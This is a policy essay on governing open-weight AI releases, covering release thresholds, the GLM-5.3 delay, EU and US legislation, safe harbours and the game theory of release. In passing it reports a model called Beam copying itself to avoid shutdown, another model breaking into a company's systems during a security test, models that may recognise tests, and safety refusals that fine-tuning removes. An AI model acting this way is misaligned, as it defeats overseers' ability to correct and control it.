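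A badly chosen threshold can also favour open models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's policy framework covers only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research. Suppose two developers each spend $800m a year on research and train equally dangerous models. One earns $600m a year from a closed service, and the other publishes its weights and earns $100m. The rules would cover only the closed developer, even though publishing weights is irreversible. This threshold seems inconsistent with Amodei's call to test *all* sufficiently capable models. A short screening test for dangerous abilities, followed by full tests for models that score highly, would fit his argument better.

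Amodei's own case depends on tests that can settle whether a model is dangerous. Tests can show that a model is dangerous more reliably than that it is safe, because a model may recognise a test and attackers may later find better ways to use the model. A common objection is that criminals will remove the safeguards after the test anyway. The best answer is for testers to remove the safeguards themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and assess the model without them. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) replies instead that people can also remove closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a closed developer can still close the accounts of people who fine-tune through its service.

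Amodei also accepts that testing must be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree because it also wants to prevent biological attacks. Without China, compulsory American tests could delay models such as Beam and Ergo while Kimi and GLM, the stronger open models, were released on schedule. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of selling any model in the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take part.

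### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published the first detailed guide from a leading Chinese developer to deciding when to release open weights. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- Deployment environment: where people will run the model, under what laws and with what oversight.
- Threat source: who or what could cause harm. This ranges from ordinary users with published tricks to groups with as much money and expertise as the developer, and includes faults in the model itself.
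- Enabling capability: the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, including by training them further.
- Societal resilience: how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example because companies that make DNA check what customers order.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when its release creates more danger than society can absorb, so the same model could be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable next year, once banks and hospitals have improved their defences.

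Open models get lower capability thresholds because a closed developer's safeguards and account checks can stop some misuse. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to use a model for a serious attack, and a closed service stops 90% of them while an open model stops none. If society can tolerate one successful attack, it can accept a closed model with which 1 in 100 of the remaining attempts would succeed, but an open model with which only 1 in 1,000 would. If better defences defeated half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, both limits could double.

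Tse and colleagues add that the limit for open models might rise over time if outsiders help find and fix the models' faults. They also accept that the comparison assumes closed developers manage their safeguards well.

The assessment puts each model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards | Publish the full weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
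| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosts take further precautions | Release in stages, admit only vetted users, or offer a hosted service while evaluating the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable in at least one field, such as biological threats or cyberattack | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

The framework rightly applies to a model's modified versions as well as the original. But it sets no numerical limit for open weights, and it lets the developer judge its own model. It is also unclear whose resilience should count. Published weights reach every country at once, so a model that Singapore's well-defended banks could withstand might be disastrous for a country whose hospitals run old software.

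The recommended amount of testing also depends on how capable an open model is compared with the best closed models. Open models that surpass them should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well behind need only simplified checks. If closed models improve quickly, an open model that would have needed an audit last year may need only a simplified check this year, although it is no safer. Tse and colleagues partly address this problem by asking developers to review how small risks accumulate over successive releases.

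### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example. The company announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model's cyber ability grew "faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from later training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On a set of 869 similar tasks with a six-hour limit, it completed 130, up from 39. A developer that relied on its tests of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated the new version's cyber ability. This supports the framework's advice to test again after any important change in training, even when the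 base model stays the same.

GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5, a version of Claude without cyber safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Z.ai's figures for Mythos 5 as 78.0 on ExploitBench and 247 tasks in six hours. Nobody had independently verified these figures.

Z.ai first shared the model with selected partners. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and said that only verified users would get its most sensitive cyber functions. Z.ai argued on X that an open world "must also have an open shield", as quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel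 Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly delayed releasing open weights for safety reasons before.

Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later. People had downloaded them 94,403 times by 2 September, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's screening and identity checks work only on its own service. The trained refusals come with the weights, but Anthropic's researchers later found them easy to bypass.

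GLM-5.3 is hard to defend as a yellow-zone release by the framework's own standards. Tse and colleagues say the remaining risk in that zone depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training. Z.ai could argue that the model belonged in the green zone because society could absorb the danger, but neither the framework nor the model card contains safety evaluation results that would support this. Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before it had finished the evaluation, so the two weeks look more like a fixed delay than a test the model could fail.

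The delay was still useful because it gave partners a chance to find and repair flaws before criminals had the model. It caused Z.ai's users little inconvenience. It also weakens the claim that Chinese developers will never slow down for safety.

### Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. The provider of a general-purpose model needn't prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share it, and the weights and basic technical information are public. The provider must still publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law.

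The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations for training, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so its developer could probably use the exemption. Training it on twice as much text would have crossed the threshold.

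Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not the weights are open. They must notify the Commission but don't need its permission to publish. The voluntary code of practice helps them comply. The French open-weight developer Mistral reportedly committed to it in 2025, which suggests that such duties needn't drive open developers away.

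Computing power is a convenient threshold because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a weak measure of danger, since GLM-5.3 became much better at cyberattack without a new base model. The exemption also depends on the licence, which has little to do with danger. The Commission's guidelines don't treat a licence as open source if it requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission. GLM-5.3's licence resembles the permissive MIT licence but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model, so the model might not qualify for the exemption even if it posed no systemic risk.

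California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies on disclosure. Since January 2026, developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500m in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't exempt open-weight models, but many open-weight developers earn too little for these additional duties to apply.

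New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They later dropped this clause, so neither state can use these laws to keep a dangerous model's weights private.

### Federal rules and bills

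President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review. MeriTalk reports that developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

The review reportedly leaves out open-weight models altogether, though the programme is secret and MacCarthy says only that it "apparently" excludes them. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies against restrictions on Chinese models. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got into an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exclusion works as he describes, a developer could avoid the review by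 publishing a model's weights, which it can't reverse. A voluntary review is also most useful before such a release, when the developer can still act on the findings.

The American AI Security Act would make reviews compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their first release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

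This is close to licensing, except that the developer can release the model if the government is late with its review. For open weights, that exception is risky if the NSA has too few staff, because a review finished after publication would be too late to prevent the release. The power to make recommendations could also be stronger than it looks. If the NSA recommended that a developer monitor its users, a closed company could comply, but an open-weight developer could do so only by keeping the weights private. The listed dangers don't include misaligned behaviour, so the review might miss a model that copies itself to avoid a shutdown, as Beam did.

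Sixty days is also a long time for American open-weight developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model that was as good. The review could nearly double that lag for an equally good American model, and Chinese developers would avoid the delay if they stayed outside the rule.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require independent audits, regular safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic's draft bill, as CNA describes it, is narrower. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, but only a federal judge could stop the model, at the Commerce Department's request. The danger would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage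 or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

The word "imminent" suits closed models much better than open ones. If a closed model might help someone build a weapon in a year, the government can wait and suspend the service when the danger grows. With open weights, the government must act before publication, when an attack may still be many months away. A judge who read the word strictly would allow the release and could do little afterwards. A better test for open weights would be whether the release creates an unacceptable risk at any time before society can adapt.

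The Senate's plans are less definite. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the draft that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge its decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests, and they had published no text by 14 September.

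| Measure | Control before release | Treatment of open weights | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disclosure, plus compulsory testing for systemic-risk models | Partial exemption, except for systemic-risk models | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure | No exemption | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure | No exemption | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Order of 2 June | Voluntary testing | Reportedly excludes them | In force |
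| American AI Security Act | Compulsory testing, close to licensing | Some NSA recommendations would be impossible to follow | House committees, November |
| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory audits and a power to block | An order can't reach published copies | House bill with 11 co-sponsors, November |
| Anthropic's draft | Compulsory testing and a judge's power to block | Size limits may leave out some developers | Private draft, November |
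| Senate draft | Duty of care and a power to block | Unsettled | Negotiations, September |

All the federal bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next Congress would then have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of those rules uncertain.

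## Rewards for safer release

Governments can also reward developers for releases that do more good than harm. In the earlier 2-point example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100m by publishing a model that left society $100m better off, so it would need a reward of more than $100m to go ahead. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance sees benefits such as lower AI costs across many industries. Developers can't charge most of the people who benefit, so any reward would probably have to come from taxpayers.

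Research on safeguards has the same problem. Suppose a new method costs $60m to develop and would save each of five developers $20m in damages. Together they would save $100m, but none would spend $60m to save $20m. A prize of more than $40m would make the work worthwhile for any one of them, and requiring the winner to publish the method would let the other four use it.

Companies share some safety work without a reward. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share open tools for safety and cybersecurity, according to Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*. Google and OpenAI had supported Nvidia's letter on open weights but did not join the alliance. Members can use many of these tools to protect themselves, so the alliance is weak evidence that companies would also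 pay for safeguards that mainly protect others.

### Grants, prizes and purchasing

| Reward | Who pays | What earns it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant or public computing time | Taxpayers | Accepting safety conditions | Take money for work it would have done anyway |
| Prize | Taxpayers or donors | A safeguard that withstands attack | Prepare only for attacks it expects |
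| Government purchasing | The agency, which gets a model in return | Meeting the agency's safety rules | Sell a safe version and publish a weaker one |
| Safe harbour | Victims, who recover less | Passing tests or following a standard | Train the model for the tests |

In its letter, Nvidia asked lawmakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to fund shared datasets and evaluation frameworks. The letter included no specific proposal, according to AI News. Nvidia would gain from such spending because it sells the chips, but the public could gain too if the money came with safety conditions. A government might require a laboratory to filter its training data and test the model after hostile fine-tuning, and hold back a quarter of the grant until it had checked the results. It would have to do this before the model was released.

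Grants would suit a university that couldn't afford liability or insurance. They would have little influence on Google, which has its own data centres, and none on an anonymous leaker.

A prize pays only for success, so the government needn't guess which research team will do best. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, a good contest would measure how much time and money attackers needed to break each entrant's safeguard. The organisers could pay half the prize at first and the rest a year later, after independent teams had tried attacks the entrants had never seen. They would also need to check that the safeguard hadn't damaged the model's ordinary abilities.

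A single prize could leave some dangers unaddressed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests. They also say it is unclear whether filtering can limit skills that both attackers and defenders use, as in cybersecurity. If a single prize rewarded only the longest-lasting safeguard, it would probably go to another method for biology. Separate prizes for safeguards in biology and cybersecurity would avoid this.

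*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a discussion draft, includes a prize competition for forecasting among its measures to help workers. Its security provisions are more relevant here. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would create centres to evaluate models' weaknesses and organise a public hackathon to test them. AI companies would have to give the maintainers of open-source software access to models that find and fix security flaws. A volunteer like the one behind XZ Utils could then repair flaws before criminals found them with an open model. This would reduce the damage a release could do, though it wouldn't make the release itself safer.

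Governments can also reward safer release through what they buy. Palantir and Nvidia plan to build custom open-weight models for American agencies, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. An agency could refuse to buy from any developer that hadn't tested its public weights against hostile fine-tuning. Agencies mostly worry about their own data, but the rule would have to cover the public version as well as the agency's own, because a criminal would use whichever was easier to misuse. The contract would also have to be large. If the developer in the 2-point example earned a 20% profit on government sales, it would need more than $500m in contracts to outweigh its $100m loss.

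### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Representative Gabe Evans, a Republican, introduced H.R. 10152 on 27 August 2026. According to the official title given in PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to support the adoption and use of American open models. A House subcommittee passed it five days later.

The bill described in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026) would require the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models, work with companies and startups, and develop policies to help them compete. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for dangers such as data leaks, censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or nuclear weapons. It would then publish a comparison of those models with American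 ones, covering adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

The announcement mentions no grants, prizes or purchases, and no tests that American developers must pass. A public comparison could still help a hospital choose a safer model. But support under the bill depends on who made a model, not on how safe it is. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would qualify if US persons had developed it and made it available, while a safer model from a Chinese state-controlled firm would not. It is also unclear how the definition would treat American models built on Chinese ones, such as Cursor's coding model. The bill would be much more useful as a reward for safer release if the department also tested American models and supported only those that did well.

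### What a safe harbour is worth

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects people from liability or penalties if they meet stated conditions. It costs the government almost nothing, but victims may have to bear losses the developer would otherwise have paid.

A complete safe harbour is worth most to the developer of the most dangerous model. A developer that would otherwise pay for all the harm saves $200m in the 2-point case and $500m in the 5-point case. The table compares a complete safe harbour with a partial one, under which a developer that passes the test pays for 40% of the harm.

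| What the developer pays | 2 points: society gains $100m | 5 points: society loses $200m |
|---|---|---|
| All the harm | −$100m | −$400m |
| Nothing, after passing a test | +$100m | +$100m |
| 40% of the harm, after passing a test | +$20m | −$100m |

If protection is complete, the test is the only safeguard against a harmful release. Partial protection adds a second safeguard, because the developer still loses money on a harmful release that the test wrongly passes. This second safeguard helps only if the developer suspects that its model is more dangerous than the test showed, but the developer often will, because it knows the model better than anyone else does.

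Partial protection also weakens the incentive to buy safeguards, unless the safeguards are a condition of getting it. Suppose that a developer in the 2-point case qualifies only if it adds a $50m safeguard that halves the harm to $100m. It then gains $10m by publishing:

$100m − $50m − (0.40 × $100m) = $10m

If it publishes without the safeguard, it loses $100m. The safeguard therefore pays for itself, and society's gain rises from $100m to $150m.

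Developers that don't expect to pay damages have little reason to want a safe harbour. A developer with $2bn in assets expects to pay only about $13m in the 2-point case, so it wouldn't spend $50m to qualify. A developer that expects nobody to trace an attack to its weights has even less reason to qualify. A safe harbour works best alongside compulsory insurance or some other measure that makes liability a real cost. A safe harbour also adds less under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful developer already owes nothing under negligence unless a court makes a mistake.

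### What California signed

An early version of California's bill SB 813 would have created a safe harbour for tested AI models. The state's attorney general could have approved private organisations to certify models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that later versions dropped this presumption.

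The presumption would have been awkward to apply to open weights because the model had to be certified at the time of the injury. If a criminal removed the refusals from a certified model and used it against a hospital, the court would have had to decide whether the altered copy still counted as certified. If the certifier withdrew its approval after finding a fault, the developer would have lost the presumption for later injuries, even though it couldn't recall the copies that caused them. That would have been harsh, but it would also have given the developer a good reason to look for faults before release.

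By July 2026 the bill instead proposed a minimum standard for complying with California law and an advanced standard for developers that went well beyond the law's requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Technology trade associations still opposed the bill. The final version left out both standards.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one. An auditor can charge a developer market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

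The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can pass the audit and still lose. The law creates no liability solely for failing to meet such a standard, but a plaintiff can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

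This rule covers people who modify or use a model as well as those who develop it. For example, the university that fine-tuned a model to diagnose rare diseases could show a jury its audit. But a careful defendant could probably have used an audit as evidence without the rule, so the law adds only a small reward for getting one. The original presumption would have encouraged testing more, but it would also have made it harder for victims to win when the certifier had missed something.

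### Passing a test and preventing harm

A developer that wants a safe harbour may find ways to pass the test without making its model any safer. It could train the model to refuse the testers' questions, although a criminal can remove those refusals in minutes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal review in which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could release them if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop. A blanket safe harbour would remove that liability even if a rushed test had let a dangerous model through.

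This is a convincing objection to complete protection, but a narrower safe harbour could answer most of it under these conditions:

- Independent testers remove the model's safeguards first and use tests that the developer hasn't seen. Their pay doesn't depend on the result.
- The developer still pays for part of the harm, and the protection covers only the dangers that the testers examined. A model that passed a biology test would get no protection for a cyberattack.
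- The developer loses the protection if it hid a bad result or, after release, failed to warn users about a serious fault.
- A public fund pays victims the share that the developer no longer owes.

The second condition matters most because no test will find everything, but it also makes a safe harbour less attractive to developers, who want certainty about what they might owe. The fund would also be expensive, with expected payments to victims of $120m at a 40% share in the 2-point case.

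The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a safe harbour used this definition instead of a pass mark, a developer couldn't qualify just by training its model to score well. But officials would have to estimate the benefits and harms of every release, and developers would find it much harder to predict whether they would qualify.

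### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The leading American laboratories have asked Congress for a different kind of safe harbour, from antitrust law. They want to cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models by Chinese companies. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute propose that Congress, in return, require any laboratory claiming the protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

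A release schedule would let companies plan products around American models, which now appear irregularly. It could also improve security. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as any DeepSeek model. An extra open release could therefore reduce some risks if it led companies to switch from DeepSeek to a model like gpt-oss.

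A laboratory would publish its weights in exchange for antitrust protection only if the protection were worth more to it than the weights. If publishing would cost Anthropic $300m in lost sales, the right to cooperate with OpenAI must be worth more than $300m, and Anthropic would still be liable for any harm the model did. Several antitrust officials doubt that laboratories need the protection. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", and Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. The department is reportedly considering new guidance. If that guidance satisfied the laboratories' lawyers, the laboratories would have no reason to publish weights in exchange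 for protection.

The protection probably has some value today. Just Security reports that the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies about security. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing statutory safe harbours only partly protect such cooperation.

Very few models may be suitable. Gupta, Fuller and Speer accept that each model must beat its Chinese rivals, be safe to publish and not threaten the laboratories' intellectual property. The best Chinese open models are close behind the best closed ones, so an American laboratory might have to publish a model close to those it was still selling. A model that beat Kimi at everything would also add to what criminals could do. A laboratory could instead try to compete on price and resistance to hijacking, without adding dangerous skills, but it is hard to make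 a model better at coding without also making it better at cyberattack.

The schedule also creates bad incentives for evaluators and laboratories. Evaluators would be under pressure to approve a model that customers were expecting on a certain date. A laboratory that wanted to keep its weights private might prefer to fail the test, since it could then keep its antitrust protection and publish nothing. Congress could prevent this by requiring the laboratory to publish a weaker model that passed if its original model did not.

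*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a rule closer to this weaker version. Laboratories would have to release models much smaller than their best ones after a set delay, so that outsiders could do safety research on them. These smaller models should be less dangerous and threaten the laboratories' sales less, but they probably wouldn't win many customers from Kimi or Qwen.

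The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that policy should not overly favour one type of model, but the trade is designed to favour one. Gupta, Fuller and Speer would answer that the laboratories are asking for a special privilege, so the public should get something in return. That is reasonable for a privilege that mainly benefits the laboratories, but less so for cooperation that protects everyone. For example, if Anthropic refused to publish its weights, it would get no new legal protection for warning OpenAI about an attempt to steal a dangerous model.

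## Agreements between rival developers and states

A developer that keeps a dangerous model private achieves little if a rival publishes an equally dangerous one a week later. Rivals could agree to withhold such models, but the agreement could fail if each gains by breaking it first, even when all prefer joint restraint. It could also fail if they all want to avoid harm but disagree about which models are dangerous. Penalties can stop a developer from breaking the agreement for profit, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes about which models are dangerous. Developers can reduce those mistakes by sharing information and deciding together.

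### The release game

Suppose two developers have equally capable models. If both keep their weights private, each gains $80m. If only one publishes, it attracts most of the users and gains $120m, while the other gains $20m. If both publish, low prices and a public backlash over misuse leave each with $40m.

| | Developer B holds back | Developer B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A holds back | A gains $80m, B gains $80m | A gains $20m, B gains $120m |
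| Developer A publishes | A gains $120m, B gains $20m | A gains $40m, B gains $40m |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains more by publishing, and the same is true for B. So both publish, and each gets half of what it would have gotten if both had held back.

A penalty of more than $40m for publishing would make holding back the better choice for both. With a $30m penalty, A would still publish if B held back, because it would gain $90m instead of $80m. But if B published, A would hold back, because publishing would gain it $10m instead of $20m. Only one developer would therefore publish, but a single release is enough to make the weights permanently public.

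The penalty must also be larger if breaches are hard to prove. Anyone can see that a company has published its weights, but it is harder to show that the model exceeds an agreed danger limit or that the company skipped a promised test. If the chance of proving a breach is 50%, the penalty must exceed $80m.

Repetition can replace a penalty. Suppose the developers face the same choice with every new model, and each will stop cooperating for good if the other publishes. Publishing now gains a developer $40m but costs it $40m in every later round. If each round matters to it *w* times as much as the one before, the later losses are worth:

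$40m × w / (1 − w)

This exceeds $40m when *w* is more than one half. A company that is running out of money, or that expects the current generation of models to determine who wins the market, may put less weight on the future than that. Retaliation also can't undo the first release.

The game doesn't fit every developer. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, so it may gain more when everyone publishes than when nobody does, and it would then have no reason to join an agreement. The table also leaves out the public. Users might lose more from joint restraint than they gain in safety.

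*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses a two-period economic model with an established developer, a new rival and a company that deploys AI models. Openness helps the rival learn, but it also attracts users whose activity makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt later. The established developer is most open when this user effect is either weak or very strong. In between, it restricts openness to slow the rival down. Rules that force it to be more open can then reduce investment and make society worse off. The economic model leaves out misuse, so it can't show how much danger to accept.

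Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. They assume that a regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both and punish violations strictly. A weak standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. A suitable standard for both can leave both better off, because it commits each to safety work that the other can rely on. Similarly, in the release game, a $50m penalty that nobody has to pay raises each developer's gain from $40m to $80m.

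### When everyone means well

Developers that care only about the public can still release a harmful model. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely someone is to be too optimistic.

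Suppose that *n* developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish, and each has a probability *q* of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is:

**1 − (1 − q)^n**

The chance that one developer judges correctly is 1 − q, and multiplying this by itself *n* times gives the chance that they all do. If *q* is 10%:

Five developers: 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

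Ten developers: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Developers use many of the same tests, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they all relied on a single test that had a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If half of each developer's 10% came from a shared flaw and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance of at least one release would be about 28% with five developers and 45% with ten. But when a shared test fails, every developer misses the danger at once, so none of them can warn the others.

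Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare the problem to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A developer that is about to publish a model should therefore ask why nobody else with a similar model has done so. The reason may be commercial. OpenAI and Google earn money from keeping their best models closed, so their decision not to publish is weak evidence that publication would be harmful. Z.ai's decision to delay the weights of GLM-5.3 was stronger evidence, because Z.ai normally publishes its weights.

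The developers could instead vote. Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one overcautious developer can block a good release. The table assumes five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong about either kind of model.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model is published | Chance that a good model is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
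| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority works very well here. If harmful and good models are equally common, requiring four votes to publish a model is better only when publishing a harmful model does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. That could be true of a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it probably isn't true of most models.

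These results hold only if the vote binds everyone who has such a model. A sixth developer not bound by the vote, with its own 10% chance of a mistake, raises the chance of a harmful release under majority rule from 0.9% to 11%.

### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and Z.ai, promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. The promise covers open-weight models, but it doesn't prevent the unilateralist's curse because each company sets its own limits. According to *Beyond the Binary*, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release openly, and outsiders can't verify whether a company follows its safety framework or whether the framework works. For example, Meta released its most advanced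 open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework, which didn't require one.

DeepSeek published a much more specific policy on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that it covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test each model it plans to publish for all four risks, with the protections of its online service removed, and then compare it with other models on each risk.

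| Level | The model's ability in the field | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the relevant safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models available through controlled services | Further analysis of unacceptable risks, strict precautions and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
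| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | The committee's approval, and an evaluation showing an ample safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally |

The policy addresses misaligned models more directly than many promises do. It covers loss of control, which Tse and colleagues left out of their framework, and distinguishes models that can deceive people from models that tend to do so.

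However, a model's level depends on what other developers have released. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model and Moonshot publishes a stronger one by mistake. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is just as dangerous as before. DeepSeek would still have to run its safety evaluations, but one developer's mistake could loosen the rules at another. The policy therefore makes DeepSeek more careful about releasing a more capable model before its rivals do than about releasing one after them.

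Outsiders can verify very little of this. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Anyone can check whether DeepSeek has published the weights, but outsiders can't see the safety margin recorded in its files. Liu doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek could address part of this doubt by publishing each model's level and test results at least a few weeks before its weights.

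The Open Secure AI Alliance calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and asks for regulatory support for them. It also promises open security tools, including NOOA, a framework that makes AI agents easier to test, trace and audit, according to Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

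People can check this promise easily by downloading the tools and trying them. It can reduce the damage that attackers do with open models, and shared tests could make members' judgements more accurate. But members promise only to share more, not to hold anything back, so the promise doesn't stop any of them from publishing first.

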